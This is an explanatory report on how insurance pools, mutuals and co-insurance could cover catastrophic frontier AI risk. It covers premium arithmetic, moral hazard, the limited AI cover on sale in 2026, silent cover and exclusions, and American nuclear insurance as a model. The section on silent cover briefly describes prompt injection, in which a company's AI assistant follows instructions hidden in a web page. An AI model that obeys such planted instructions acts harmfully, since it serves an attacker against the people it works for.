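# Insurance pools for frontier AI risk: who decides claims, prices and safety conditions

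## How insurers share a risk and delegate decisions

In an insurance pool, several insurers, or the insured companies themselves, share the premiums and losses for one class of risk under standing rules. Pools exist for losses too large for any single insurer, such as those from a nuclear accident. Researchers and insurers have proposed one for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the insurance those companies can buy would cover far less than the losses from a catastrophe. As of October 2026, no such pool appears to be operating.

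Frontier AI risk is difficult to insure partly because of its size and partly because insurers have to judge it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurer, put the most cover that any one company can assemble from commercial insurers at about $20bn, spread over several policies. Twenty insurers can split a $2bn loss, but they cannot each send engineers into an AI laboratory, and the laboratory would probably not let them in. In practice, one insurer inspects the laboratory and the rest rely on its report. Explaining why the others should pay on that insurer's judgement that a developer is safe, or a claim payable, has to start with what each party owes the others.

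### Who pays what

Suppose that an AI model causes damage and a court orders its developer to pay $115m. The developer's insurance has a deductible, the part of each loss that the developer pays, of $10m. It also has a policy limit, the most that the insurance will pay, of $100m. The developer therefore pays $15m, which is the deductible plus the $5m above the limit. Who pays the remaining $100m depends on how the insurers share the risk. Insurers A, B and C below are invented.

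| Arrangement | What it is | Who pays the $100m |
|---|---|---|
| Co-insurance | Several insurers each cover a stated share of the same policy | A owes the developer $50m, B owes $30m and C owes $20m |
| Reinsurance | An insurer buys insurance for itself against the claims it must pay | A owes the developer the whole $100m and collects, say, $60m from its reinsurer |
| Pool | Members share premiums and losses for a class of risk by standing rules | A, B and C bear $50m, $30m and $20m, and split every other loss in the class the same way |
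| Mutual | The companies that buy the insurance own the insurer | The mutual pays; with five equal members each ends up $20m poorer, including the one that caused the damage |
| Pure captive | One company owns an insurer that covers only that company | The developer's own subsidiary pays, so the loss stays in the corporate group unless the captive has bought reinsurance |
| Joint underwriting association | Insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market will not take | The association pays, and an insurer with a 5% share bears $5m |

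Co-insurance and reinsurance can leave A paying a similar amount, but they differ a good deal for the developer when another insurer goes bankrupt. Under co-insurance, the developer is $20m short if C goes bankrupt, because A does not owe C's share. Under reinsurance, A still owes the developer the full amount even if its reinsurer goes bankrupt.

A pool can take either legal form, direct insurance or reinsurance. In Australia, AASB's *Underwriting Pools and Coinsurance*, a rule of the national accounting standards board, classifies a pool by who accepts the business. If a non-insurer agent accepts risks and pays claims for the members, each member records its portion as direct insurance. If a member writes the policy itself, the other members' portions count as reinsurance. The form affects what happens when a member disagrees with a delegated decision. In a pool of direct insurers, that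 member may end up in a dispute with the developer. Under reinsurance, the developer deals with one insurer, and the members dispute the decision among themselves.

The categories overlap. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016) pointed out that the European Union's competition rule of the time defined a pool broadly enough to include a group of insurers that underwrites through a lead insurer, which most people would call co-insurance. Captives and mutuals overlap too. *Captive Insurance Companies*, a guide from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, counts risk retention groups as captives, and such a group may be a mutual. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the mutual it suggests for AI developers as a group captive. Risk sharing depends on the number of owners, so a pure captive with one owner does not share risk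 with anyone else.

In co-insurance, the lead insurer, here A, negotiates the policy with the developer and makes decisions for the other insurers as far as the contract allows. B and C, called followers, take their shares on A's terms. EU law sets conditions for a cross-border form of co-insurance, one of which is that the lead "determines the terms and conditions of insurance and rating" (rating means working out the price). EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reproduces this condition in its rulebook.

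### What the premium has to cover

An insurer that charged only its expected losses would go bankrupt in the first bad year. It needs capital, money beyond the expected claims that is there to pay for bad years, and the investors who supply that money want a return on it. So a premium has three ingredients: the expected loss, expenses (with some profit), and the cost of capital. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, write it like this:

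premium = (1 + μ) × expected payout + r × (tail payout − expected payout)

The loading μ covers administration and profit, and r is the yearly cost of each dollar of capital. The tail payout, which actuaries call conditional value-at-risk, is the average payout in the worst years, say the worst 0.5%. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki built their model for AI systems that sort cases into two classes, such as software that reads mammograms, but the formula doesn't depend on that.

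An invented example shows how much the capital term matters. Five developers each have a 1% chance every year of causing a $2bn loss, and a pool covers all five in full, so its total limit is $10bn. The expected loss is 5 × 1% × $2bn, or $100m a year. The pool must hold enough capital to pay its losses in all but one year in 200, capital costs 10% a year, and expenses are zero.

If the five losses are independent, about 95.1% of years have no loss and 4.8% have exactly one. Only about 0.1% of years have two or more, which is rarer than one year in 200, so $2bn of capital is enough. That capital costs $200m a year, and the total premium is about $300m. Each developer pays $60m for $2bn of cover, or about 3% of the limit.

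Now suppose that a single shared flaw causes all the losses, so either everybody has a loss or nobody does. The expected loss is still $100m, but once in a hundred years the pool owes $10bn, and it must hold that much to meet the same standard. The capital costs $1bn a year, which raises the premium to about $1.1bn, or 11% of the limit.

A developer outside any pool would have to set aside the full $2bn, because a 1% annual chance of losing it is more frequent than one year in 200. Five developers would need $10bn between them, whereas a pool would need only $2bn if their losses were independent. That saving is the financial case for pooling, but it disappears if all five share a flaw that causes their losses together.

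Real risks would fall somewhere between these two cases, where a small change in the split between shared and separate risk can greatly change the capital and premium. Suppose a shared flaw strikes all five developers with a probability of 0.4% a year, and each has a further 0.6% chance of a loss of its own. Years with more than $2bn of losses are then still slightly rarer than one in 200, so the capital stays at $2bn and the premium at about 3%. If the split is instead 0.6% shared and 0.4% separate, the capital rises to $10bn and the premium to 11%. An underwriter could not tell from any claims history which split is right. The tail average in the formula above changes less abruptly, since it already gives about $8.5bn of capital and a premium above 9% when the shared probability is 0.4%. Choosing between the tail average and the one-in-200 threshold is also a judgement, and whoever sets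 the pool's price chooses both the split and the measure on behalf of every member.

Insurers use the term accumulation risk when many policies that look separate depend on one source of loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, a group that includes insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, include a loading for it in their pricing formula. They multiply the severity of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI, adjust for the system, the sector and accumulation, and then add a profit margin. They also point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for models that businesses reach through a programming interface, so one defect can hit thousands of business customers at once. In a pool of developers, simultaneous losses would need a different common cause, perhaps a safeguard method that all of them copied or a software library that all of them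 run.

### What insurance does to incentives

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover has little financial reason to delay a release for more tests. Trout argues that the effect depends mainly on the policy limit, since the more the insurer would pay, the less reason the developer has to take care. Insurers counter this with deductibles, inspections, and prices based on each customer's precautions. They can also make cover conditional on safety practices and refuse claims when the customer has broken the terms.

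The evidence Trout collects on whether insurers overcome moral hazard is mixed. Insurance against small, frequent pollution was sometimes associated with more pollution, while insurance against large releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced them. This seems encouraging for a pool that would cover only catastrophes, but inspectors know what a sound tank looks like, and nobody can say with much confidence what a sound frontier model looks like. A liability insurer can also cut its payouts by helping its customer avoid blame for accidents rather than by preventing them, for instance by keeping damaging findings out of the record. Trout regards this as the worst failure of the approach and favours stricter, clearer liability rules to prevent it. Trout also finds that mutuals control moral hazard better than insurers with outside investors do, because the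 members pay for one another's carelessness and know what to look for.

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to end up with the insurer that knows least about them. Suppose the five developers again have independent losses and pay premiums of $60m each, but the 1% chance of a loss is only an average. Three careful developers each have a 0.1% chance, one has 1.7% and one has 3%. A careful developer's expected loss is $2m a year. If it knows that, it may well leave rather than pay $60m. If all three leave, the pool still faces $94m of expected losses and still needs $2bn of capital, so the two remaining members would have to pay about $147m each. The pool can prevent this only by distinguishing careful developers from careless ones, which requires somebody to examine all five closely.

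A company is judgment-proof when it owes more than it owns, because no court can collect the difference. A developer with $500m of assets and a 1% chance each year of a $2bn liability can lose at most $500m, so its expected loss is $5m a year, while the expected harm to others is $20m. It has little reason to pay $60m for insurance that would mostly protect its victims. Trout therefore argues that voluntary purchase will not solve the problem and that the law would have to require cover. In theory, the prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage spending on safety, because a company bankrupted by an accident would lose any money it had saved to its creditors, which lowers the effective cost of safety. But this effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely, so it gives little reassurance about catastrophes.

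Trout used finances from mid-2025 to test which frontier developers could pay a $20bn liability and which were judgment-proof. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, and many of the startups probably could not. The leading startups have grown a great deal since, so the finding about startups is out of date. Trout also came to think that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort safety decisions at least as much as limited assets do. If that is right, a law that only made developers able to pay would leave much of their behaviour unchanged.

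Moral hazard also arises between the insurers. Suppose the lead could spend $1m investigating a claim and save the co-insurers $5m between them in unjustified payments. With a 50% share of the policy, the lead saves $2.5m for itself and has good reason to investigate. With a 10% share, it saves $500,000, half the cost of the investigation, and will be tempted to approve the claim without investigating unless the followers contribute. Adverse selection arises too, since a lead that knows more than its followers can keep large shares of the policies it likes and small shares of the rest.

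### Three decisions to delegate

Followers can delegate decisions about the price and terms, claims, and the safety conditions that the policy places on the developer. They need not delegate all three to the same party.

In co-insurance, the price and terms are set before any loss, so a follower that dislikes them can protect itself by declining to take a share. A pool member usually gives up that protection because it has agreed in advance to take its portion of whatever the manager accepts. The lead's estimates can also affect a follower's accounts. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which insurers know as Solvency II, lets each co-insurer in the cross-border arrangement use its home country's rules to calculate the money it sets aside for future claims, but the amount must be at least what the lead has determined. An overly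 pessimistic lead therefore costs its followers money, though followers can reserve more if they think the lead is too optimistic.

Claims come after the loss, when the followers can no longer leave. Somebody has to decide whether the policy covers the event, whether the developer broke its terms, and how much is due. They must also decide whether several losses count as one event when limits and deductibles apply, which insurers call aggregation. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They expect AI to be harder still, because the usual tests of closeness in time and place fit digital failures badly. In the five-developer example, suppose the pool's rules cap payment at $2bn per event and one flaw hits all five developers. The members pay $2bn if this counts as one event and $10bn if it counts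 as five. The facts may be the same in both cases, and the choice depends on how the claims handler reads a clause, and often on technical logs that only the developer holds.

Safety conditions apply throughout the policy. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki give an unusually clear example, in which software scores each mammogram and flags every score above a threshold, and the insurer makes a particular threshold a condition of cover. The provider signs a record of its settings, the system logs the threshold used for every decision, auditors check the logs, and the policy excludes claims from decisions made at any other setting. In their case study, providers with badly adjusted settings gained a lot from the required change, but some whose settings were already partly right were worse off. Their analysis also assumes that the insurer can observe and enforce the threshold. A frontier model has no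 single setting like this. "Test adequately before release" may be a sensible condition, but two competent auditors could read the same test results and disagree about whether the developer has met it.

### What "bind" can mean

Asking whether the lead's judgement binds others mixes up three different things. Suppose A, as lead, decides that the $100m claim from the start of this section is payable.

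B may have to pay its $30m even if it thinks A was wrong. It has to if it signed a follow clause, a contract term by which followers or reinsurers accept specified decisions of the lead or the reinsured insurer. B is then bound by its own agreement, even if A decided badly, as long as A's decision was within the terms. The clause's wording and the courts may limit this obligation.

A contract cannot give B reason to believe A. That depends on what A was able to inspect, how well A has judged similar cases, how much of the loss A bears itself, and whether A can show its evidence to others. B may still have good reason to sign the clause without having good reason to believe each decision under it, because contesting every claim costs money and a few wrong payments may cost less. This works when claims are many and small enough for errors to average out. Errors have little chance to average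 out when the risk is one possible $2bn loss in a century.

The developer may have to obey a safety condition under its own policy. The followers' agreement with A adds nothing to that obligation. The insurers cannot switch off a model, but they can raise the premium, cancel the cover or refuse a claim. The developer's incentive to comply therefore depends largely on how much it values the insurance. A company that needs insurance to operate will think hard before breaching a condition, but one that bought its policy voluntarily and has too few assets to pay a large judgment may accept losing it.

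Refusing the claim is the harshest of these sanctions, and in liability insurance it also hurts accident victims who had no part in the breach. If the developer ignored a safety condition and A rightly refuses to pay, the victims can still sue the developer, but they can collect no more than the developer owns.

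## The insurance AI developers can buy in 2026

If the largest AI developers broke a safety condition in 2026 and lost their insurance, they would probably not mind much, because the cover they can buy is small compared with both their possible liabilities and their cash.

A frontier developer's liability insurance pays when somebody sues the developer, and a business that uses the developer's model has separate policies for lawsuits against the business. If a bank's chatbot runs on a developer's model and gives customers wrong tax advice, the customers will probably sue the bank, so the bank's insurer pays first. The developer's insurance matters only if the bank or its insurer can recover money from the developer, and the bank's contract with the developer may cap that amount. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report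 from the Washington think tank CSIS, such caps push the remaining risk to the businesses, and from them to consumers.

### Cover sold specifically for AI

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50m, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS finds that specialist AI policies cover at most $25m to $50m per customer. Munich Re has sold its AI product since 2018, mainly to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when the world stops resembling the data that a model learned from (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). CSIS describes one case in which Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Munich Re could test the tool on the one job it does, which no insurer can do for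 a general-purpose model.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, insures AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Fortune (2025) gave examples of what AIUC's policy could cover, such as a sales agent that leaks customers' personal data or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. AIUC also runs its own audit, AIUC-1, and Kvist expects systems that pass to get better insurance terms. This account comes from the seller in the month the company launched, and it describes what AIUC hoped to cover, which may differ from what it will pay.

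AIUC has backing from Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace. Startups like AIUC usually sell policies on behalf of established insurers that supply the capital. If AIUC does too, its insurers already rely on an audit by a company that also wants to sell the policy.

Testudo, a British AI insurer, also has ties to Lloyd's. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an obvious interest in advertising a shortage, but the buyers have also described one.

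The wording of AI policies can restrict coverage as much as their limits do. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A frontier developer releases new models several times a year and cannot fully explain any of them, so such a policy might not cover its main product.

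CSIS attributes the shortage partly to the nature of the risk. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. Generative AI failed outright on three: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know far more about the risk than insurers do. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of the three, since insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether their customers' claimed safeguards exist. Pooling money mostly helps with the maximum possible loss.

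### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both buy ordinary corporate insurance. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, online in June 2026, lists cyber, property and general liability cover. It also lists directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives against personal liability, and errors-and-omissions cover, which pays for claims over faulty services. Anthropic's April 2026 advertisement for a *Head of Insurance & Business Risk* has a similar list, and the company wants the new head to build the function "from the ground up".

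The only public figure for OpenAI's AI cover is second-hand and a year old. Dey (2025), writing for Reuters, summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower, and Reuters could not verify the report. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. If the $300m figure is right, several insurers probably share the cover, because each offers so little for AI, and some of them may already be following a lead insurer.

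According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed a captive. The 2026 advertisement lists evaluating captives, "including feasibility analysis", among the new head's duties, which suggests that OpenAI had not decided whether to use one. Anthropic wants its own head of insurance to decide when to insure, self-insure or use captives. Neither advertisement shows that the company already has a captive. Any reinsurer a captive approached would find the risk as hard to judge as other insurers do.

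Anthropic was using its own funds for part of the cost of claims such as its $1.5bn settlement with authors whose books it had used, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dey. A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It is five times OpenAI's reported cover, but it concerned copyright, and an insurer might treat an accident quite differently.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, or S-1, the document that a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, the National Law Review reports, Anthropic warns that its insurance may not cover all liabilities from other people's misuse of its models, from the models' own behaviour, or from their use in high-risk settings. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. CBS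 News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes its warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough "capacity or expertise" to insure a catastrophe. Press accounts of the filing don't give the limits of the policies Anthropic holds.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, and the word "may" doesn't show that a company has surveyed the market. But Anthropic mentions expertise as well as capacity, and capacity is the only one of the two that a pool would be sure to add.

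Anthropic's own funds are far larger than any policy on sale. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4bn in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3bn in short-term investments, according to a passage of its filing quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | Munich Re's highest stated limit for AI errors | Hindustan Times |
| Up to $300m | OpenAI's reported AI cover in 2025, which one source disputed | Dey |
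| $1.5bn | Anthropic's copyright settlement | Dey |
| $131.7bn | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 | thezvi |

On paper, Anthropic could now pay the $20bn liability that Trout used to test which developers were judgment-proof. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450bn over the next seven to ten years, and the company cannot cancel most of them. After a catastrophe, victims might have to compete with cloud providers for the money Anthropic had left.

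A $50m policy is worth about 0.04% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, so the threat of losing it will not delay the release of a model. Developers may still want one to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and will bear some of it. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies for this purpose. Insurers often test the models in simulations before agreeing to cover them. If reassurance is the purpose, the quality of the examination and the amount the insurer could lose by being wrong both matter more than the policy's limit.

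Directors-and-officers cover may give insurers more influence, because executives care about their own money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested it could strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny executives cover. This might push executives to fix problems, but it would also give them a reason to avoid putting problems in writing, which is the failure of liability insurance that Trout fears most.

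No insurer, broker or developer appears to have announced a pool, consortium or mutual for frontier AI risk by late 2026, though a private arrangement could exist. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) argues for creating a developers' mutual.

### Silent cover and the 2026 exclusions

Most insurance that would pay for an AI loss today neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Whether a policy pays depends on how people interpret wording that predates the technology. Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall into this category. As a broker, Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so its estimate isn't neutral, but it is plausible given how few specialist policies exist.

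Leung and colleagues give a good example of the disputes that can arise when a policy doesn't mention AI. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to a computer system. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads and follows them, the attacker has not broken into anything in the ordinary sense. The insurer and the customer could reasonably disagree about whether the policy applies.

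Leung and colleagues tried to map such gaps across the market. They paired 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, making 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classed each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, then settled disagreements by discussion. They found that insurers specialise by type of loss. Munich Re concentrates on drift, for instance, while the insurer Armilla and parts of Lloyd's concentrate on invented answers and wider AI liability. The researchers acknowledge a large weakness in their method. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's publicity named it, without seeing the contract, so real cover is probably narrower than their map shows.

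Insurers are now stating in their policies whether they cover AI, and they often exclude it. Verisk, a company whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of the year, but it doesn't name the review behind that count.

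The last number works out at about 48 exclusions per state, so it probably reflects several dozen insurers filing much the same form in state after state. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. The 2027 renewals will show how many insurers use them.

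Small differences in an exclusion's wording could decide large claims. Some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular AI-related loss, and others to any claim "arising out of" what an AI system produced. Suppose a customer trips on a broken step in a shop because an AI-written maintenance schedule missed it. The claim is for a broken ankle, so the first wording probably leaves it covered. Under the second, the insurer could argue that it doesn't have to pay. The second wording would be much worse for a frontier developer. Nearly everything it sells is the output of generative AI, so its general liability policy would cover little beyond accidents at its offices.

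Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes. It said it would advise clients to leave insurers that exclude it. Marsh acts for the buyers and has a commercial interest in broad cover, but its threat may still slow the exclusions down.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed report published in September 2026 by the American research institute RAND, compared this market with the harm AI has caused. Its researchers examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws, and the policy forms that insurers file in the "admitted market". They used the forms to check whether insurers were covering AI, excluding it, amending older policies or not mentioning it. Misinformation was the most common problem in the incidents, while the lawsuits were mostly about intellectual property. RAND concludes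 that businesses are adopting AI faster than a fragmented insurance market can respond.

This difference between incidents and lawsuits makes AI risk hard to price. Liability insurers learn mainly from lawsuits, and the AI lawsuits on record are mostly about copyright. Neither the recorded incidents nor the lawsuits include a catastrophe. The filings are also a better guide to coverage for ordinary businesses than for frontier developers, because insurers usually cover very large or unusual American risks outside the admitted market, where they generally don't have to file their policy wording.

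### One model failure under thousands of policies

Silent cover becomes more dangerous when many policyholders use the same model. Trout and colleagues put the three largest providers' share of the whole market at over 80%, but an insurer can't work out from that figure how many of its own customers depend on each provider. Many customers may not know which provider they depend on, because the model is built into software they bought from another company.

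Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and in a normal year ten of them make an AI-related claim of $500,000 each, or $5m in total. Now suppose 3,000 of them use software built on one model, and an update makes the model reveal confidential data. If one in ten of those businesses faces a claim of the same size, the insurer owes $150m on 300 claims, as much as it would lose in 30 normal years. The businesses may otherwise be as different as a bakery, a law firm and a hospital, so an underwriter who never asked which model they used would think the risks were well spread.

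RAND identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate like this across different types of insurance. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few models as the only new insurability problem among those they studied, because insurers have met versions of the others before. They report that Kevin Kalinich of Aon made the same point to the Financial Times, saying that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not easily price a model provider's mistake that reaches many customers at once. As with the developers who share a flaw, insurers also need far more capital to cover such losses than independent ones.

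The customers' policies and the developer's own insurance can then both pay for the same failure. After paying its 300 customers, the insurer in the example may try to recover the money from the developer, up to any cap in the contracts, and the developer would claim on its own policy. If the insurer also held a share of that policy, it could lose money on both. The same could happen to any insurer that joined a future developers' pool while also insuring ordinary businesses. Before joining, an insurer would need to know how much it could already lose on the same models, and it can't reliably find out while most of its AI cover is silent.

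## US nuclear power: a pool run by insurers and a mutual owned by operators

American insurers avoid this kind of hidden accumulation in nuclear power by keeping reactor accidents out of their ordinary policies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, and a single pool writes all the nuclear liability insurance. Each member can use its share of the pool to work out what a reactor accident would cost it.

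American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurance companies that covers harm to the public. The companies that operate the reactors own a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage at the plant itself. In both, most of the companies that bear the losses rely on someone else's inspections.

### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s utilities were wary of building reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress wanted the reactors built and any victims compensated. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped the total liability for one accident and arranged funding up to the cap, at first partly from the federal government. Today the money comes first from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), then from the operators of every large reactor in the country, and after that from whatever Congress decides to provide.

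ANI insures each reactor site for $500m. The Act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires operators of large reactors to carry as much insurance as private insurers will provide, so $500m is also roughly the private market's limit.

If the damage exceeds $500m, operators split the excess equally across all large reactors, wherever the accident happened. ANI collects the money as a retrospective premium, which falls due only after a loss. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (2026) caps this premium at $158.026m per reactor for each accident, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs short. With 95 participating reactors, the operators' share comes to about $15bn before the surcharge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this layer as self-insurance by the nuclear industry.

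Three invented accidents show how the layers work:

| Damage to the public | ANI's insurance | All reactor operators | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3bn | $500m | $2.5bn, or about $26m per reactor | Nothing |
| $20bn | $500m | About $15.8bn, or about $166m per reactor | About $3.7bn |

Congress has committed only to consider further help for victims if the operators' money runs out. Operators have to pay at most $24.714m a year per reactor for one accident, so collecting the full charge would take until the seventh year. A federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money before more than 15% of it is spent.

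The regulations cover the risk that an operator refuses to pay for another operator's accident. Every year each operator must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an operator still doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on all its property. The NRC can also suspend the operating licence and eventually terminate it.

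The operators' layer is also the source of the growth in cover. When insurers formed the pool in 1956, they offered $60m of cover, when no other American industry had ever obtained more than $15m. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the NRC, values that $60m at about $546m in 2019 prices. ANI's limit in 2019 was $450m, so after sixty years of experience insurers were risking less per site in real terms than they did at the start.

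The operator that caused an accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other operator. If a company with one reactor causes $15bn of damage, ANI's insurance pays the first $500m and the company owes about $153m of the rest. A company with one well-run reactor a thousand miles away owes the same amount. Sharing the cost this way weakens each operator's reason to be careful, but it gives all of them a strong reason to watch one another.

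### One policy for everyone involved

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. American nuclear law achieves this through the insurance policy. In a severe accident, which the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the insurers and everyone they cover give up most of their usual legal defences. A farmer whose land is contaminated has to show that the plant caused it, but not that the operator made a mistake.

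Defendants keep their defences unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that an accident is severe enough. The damage thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) include five or more people off the site dying or going to hospital within 30 days, or $5m of damage in total.

Channelling means directing all the liability for an accident to one party, here the operator. If a faulty valve causes a release of radiation, the victims may sue the company that made the valve, but the operator's policy pays because it covers anyone who might be legally responsible, except the federal government. Arceneaux and colleagues call this economic channelling because it determines only where the money comes from, not whom the victims can sue.

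Insurers like channelling because it lets them know how much they could lose. Without it, the valve maker, the builder and the operator would each want a policy. An insurer that covered all three might have to pay three times for one accident, so it would offer each of them less cover. AI insurance in 2026 resembles nuclear insurance without channelling, since one insurer may cover a bank, the company that built its chatbot and the developer of the underlying model.

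### How ANI decides for its members

ANI is a voluntary joint underwriting association, not an insurer. It issues policies, collects premiums and handles claims for its members, who supply the cover. In 2019 it had 23 members. Each had agreed in a signed declaration to pay a fixed portion of insured losses, up to a maximum for each policy, in return for the same portion of the premiums after expenses.

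ANI combines the two legal forms a pool can take. Members licensed in every American jurisdiction appear on the policy as direct insurers. The other members reinsure them, so all members share the same losses. Under the sample policy in the Code of Federal Regulations, members are liable "severally and not jointly", so, as in ordinary co-insurance, no member has to pay another's share.

The sample policy, an older version, names a single agent to act for the insurers "with respect to all matters pertaining to this insurance". Any agreement the agent makes binds the insurers. The insurers may settle claims as they think best, so when ANI's staff settle a claim on their behalf, every member must pay its share and cannot review the claim afterwards to decide whether it agrees.

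The members have some control over ANI. Their representatives make up its board, and committees advise on underwriting, claims and finance. But members probably find the delegation easy to accept mainly because each can lose so little. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, ANI's members kept 66% of the risk on each policy in 2019, NEIL reinsured 27.1% and other reinsurers took the rest. On a $450m policy the members' part was $297m, or about $13m each on average. The 23 members had more than $300bn of capital between them, so a full payout on one policy would have cost the average member about 0.1% of its capital.

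A member insurer that loses confidence in the business can leave the pool. Several withdrew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because ANI's policies cover terrorism at reactors. One left after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, although ANI had insured no loss there. An insurer that leaves takes on no new risk, but under the sample policy it stays liable for damage caused in the years it signed for. ANI has recently received claims about radiation exposure from as far back as the 1960s.

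Under the sample policy, if radioactive material from two insured plants contributes to the same damage, the event counts as one occurrence and the insurers' total payment is capped at a fixed amount. The clause doesn't address separate accidents at plants in different states caused by the same design flaw. That case would matter more for AI developers whose systems share a flaw.

### From an inspection to a premium

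ANI prices reactors largely by judgement because there have been too few serious accidents to calculate a rate from past losses. The insurance chapter of the report to Congress, much of which ANI contributed, describes judgement as the main factor in the price. A frontier AI pool would have the same lack of data, but ANI insures reactors despite it, so this alone can't make the risk uninsurable.

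The underwriters base their judgement on the type of reactor, its use, its power, its containment structure, and the number of people and value of property nearby. Size and location usually matter most. The underwriters then compare the reactor's operating record with those of all the other reactors they insure, and give it a discount or a surcharge. An inspection can affect the premium through this adjustment, which ANI calls the Engineering Rating Factor.

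Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect the plants. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the visits as a way to protect its members and reinsurers, collect information for pricing and recommend improvements. The engineers tend to know the industry well. For example, Seth Breitmaier, who directs specialty risk engineering at ANI, has worked there for 15 years, according to *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview by the insurance broker WTW.

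Suppose an ANI engineer visits a plant with one reactor and finds that staff have neglected the monitors that measure radioactive releases. The engineer reports this to the operator and recommends a repair. The finding also goes to ANI's underwriters, who compare the plant with others and add a surcharge of, say, 10%. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, so the surcharge would cost the operator about $110,000 a year.

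The operator will probably get much of its $110,000 surcharge back. ANI puts about 75% of every premium into a reserve fund for the industry's claims and returns what is left ten years later. For premiums paid in 2008, it returned about 92% of the reserve. At that rate, the operator would recover about $76,000, leaving a cost of about $34,000 before interest. At the average rate for premiums paid between 1957 and 2008, which was 62%, the surcharge would cost about $59,000.

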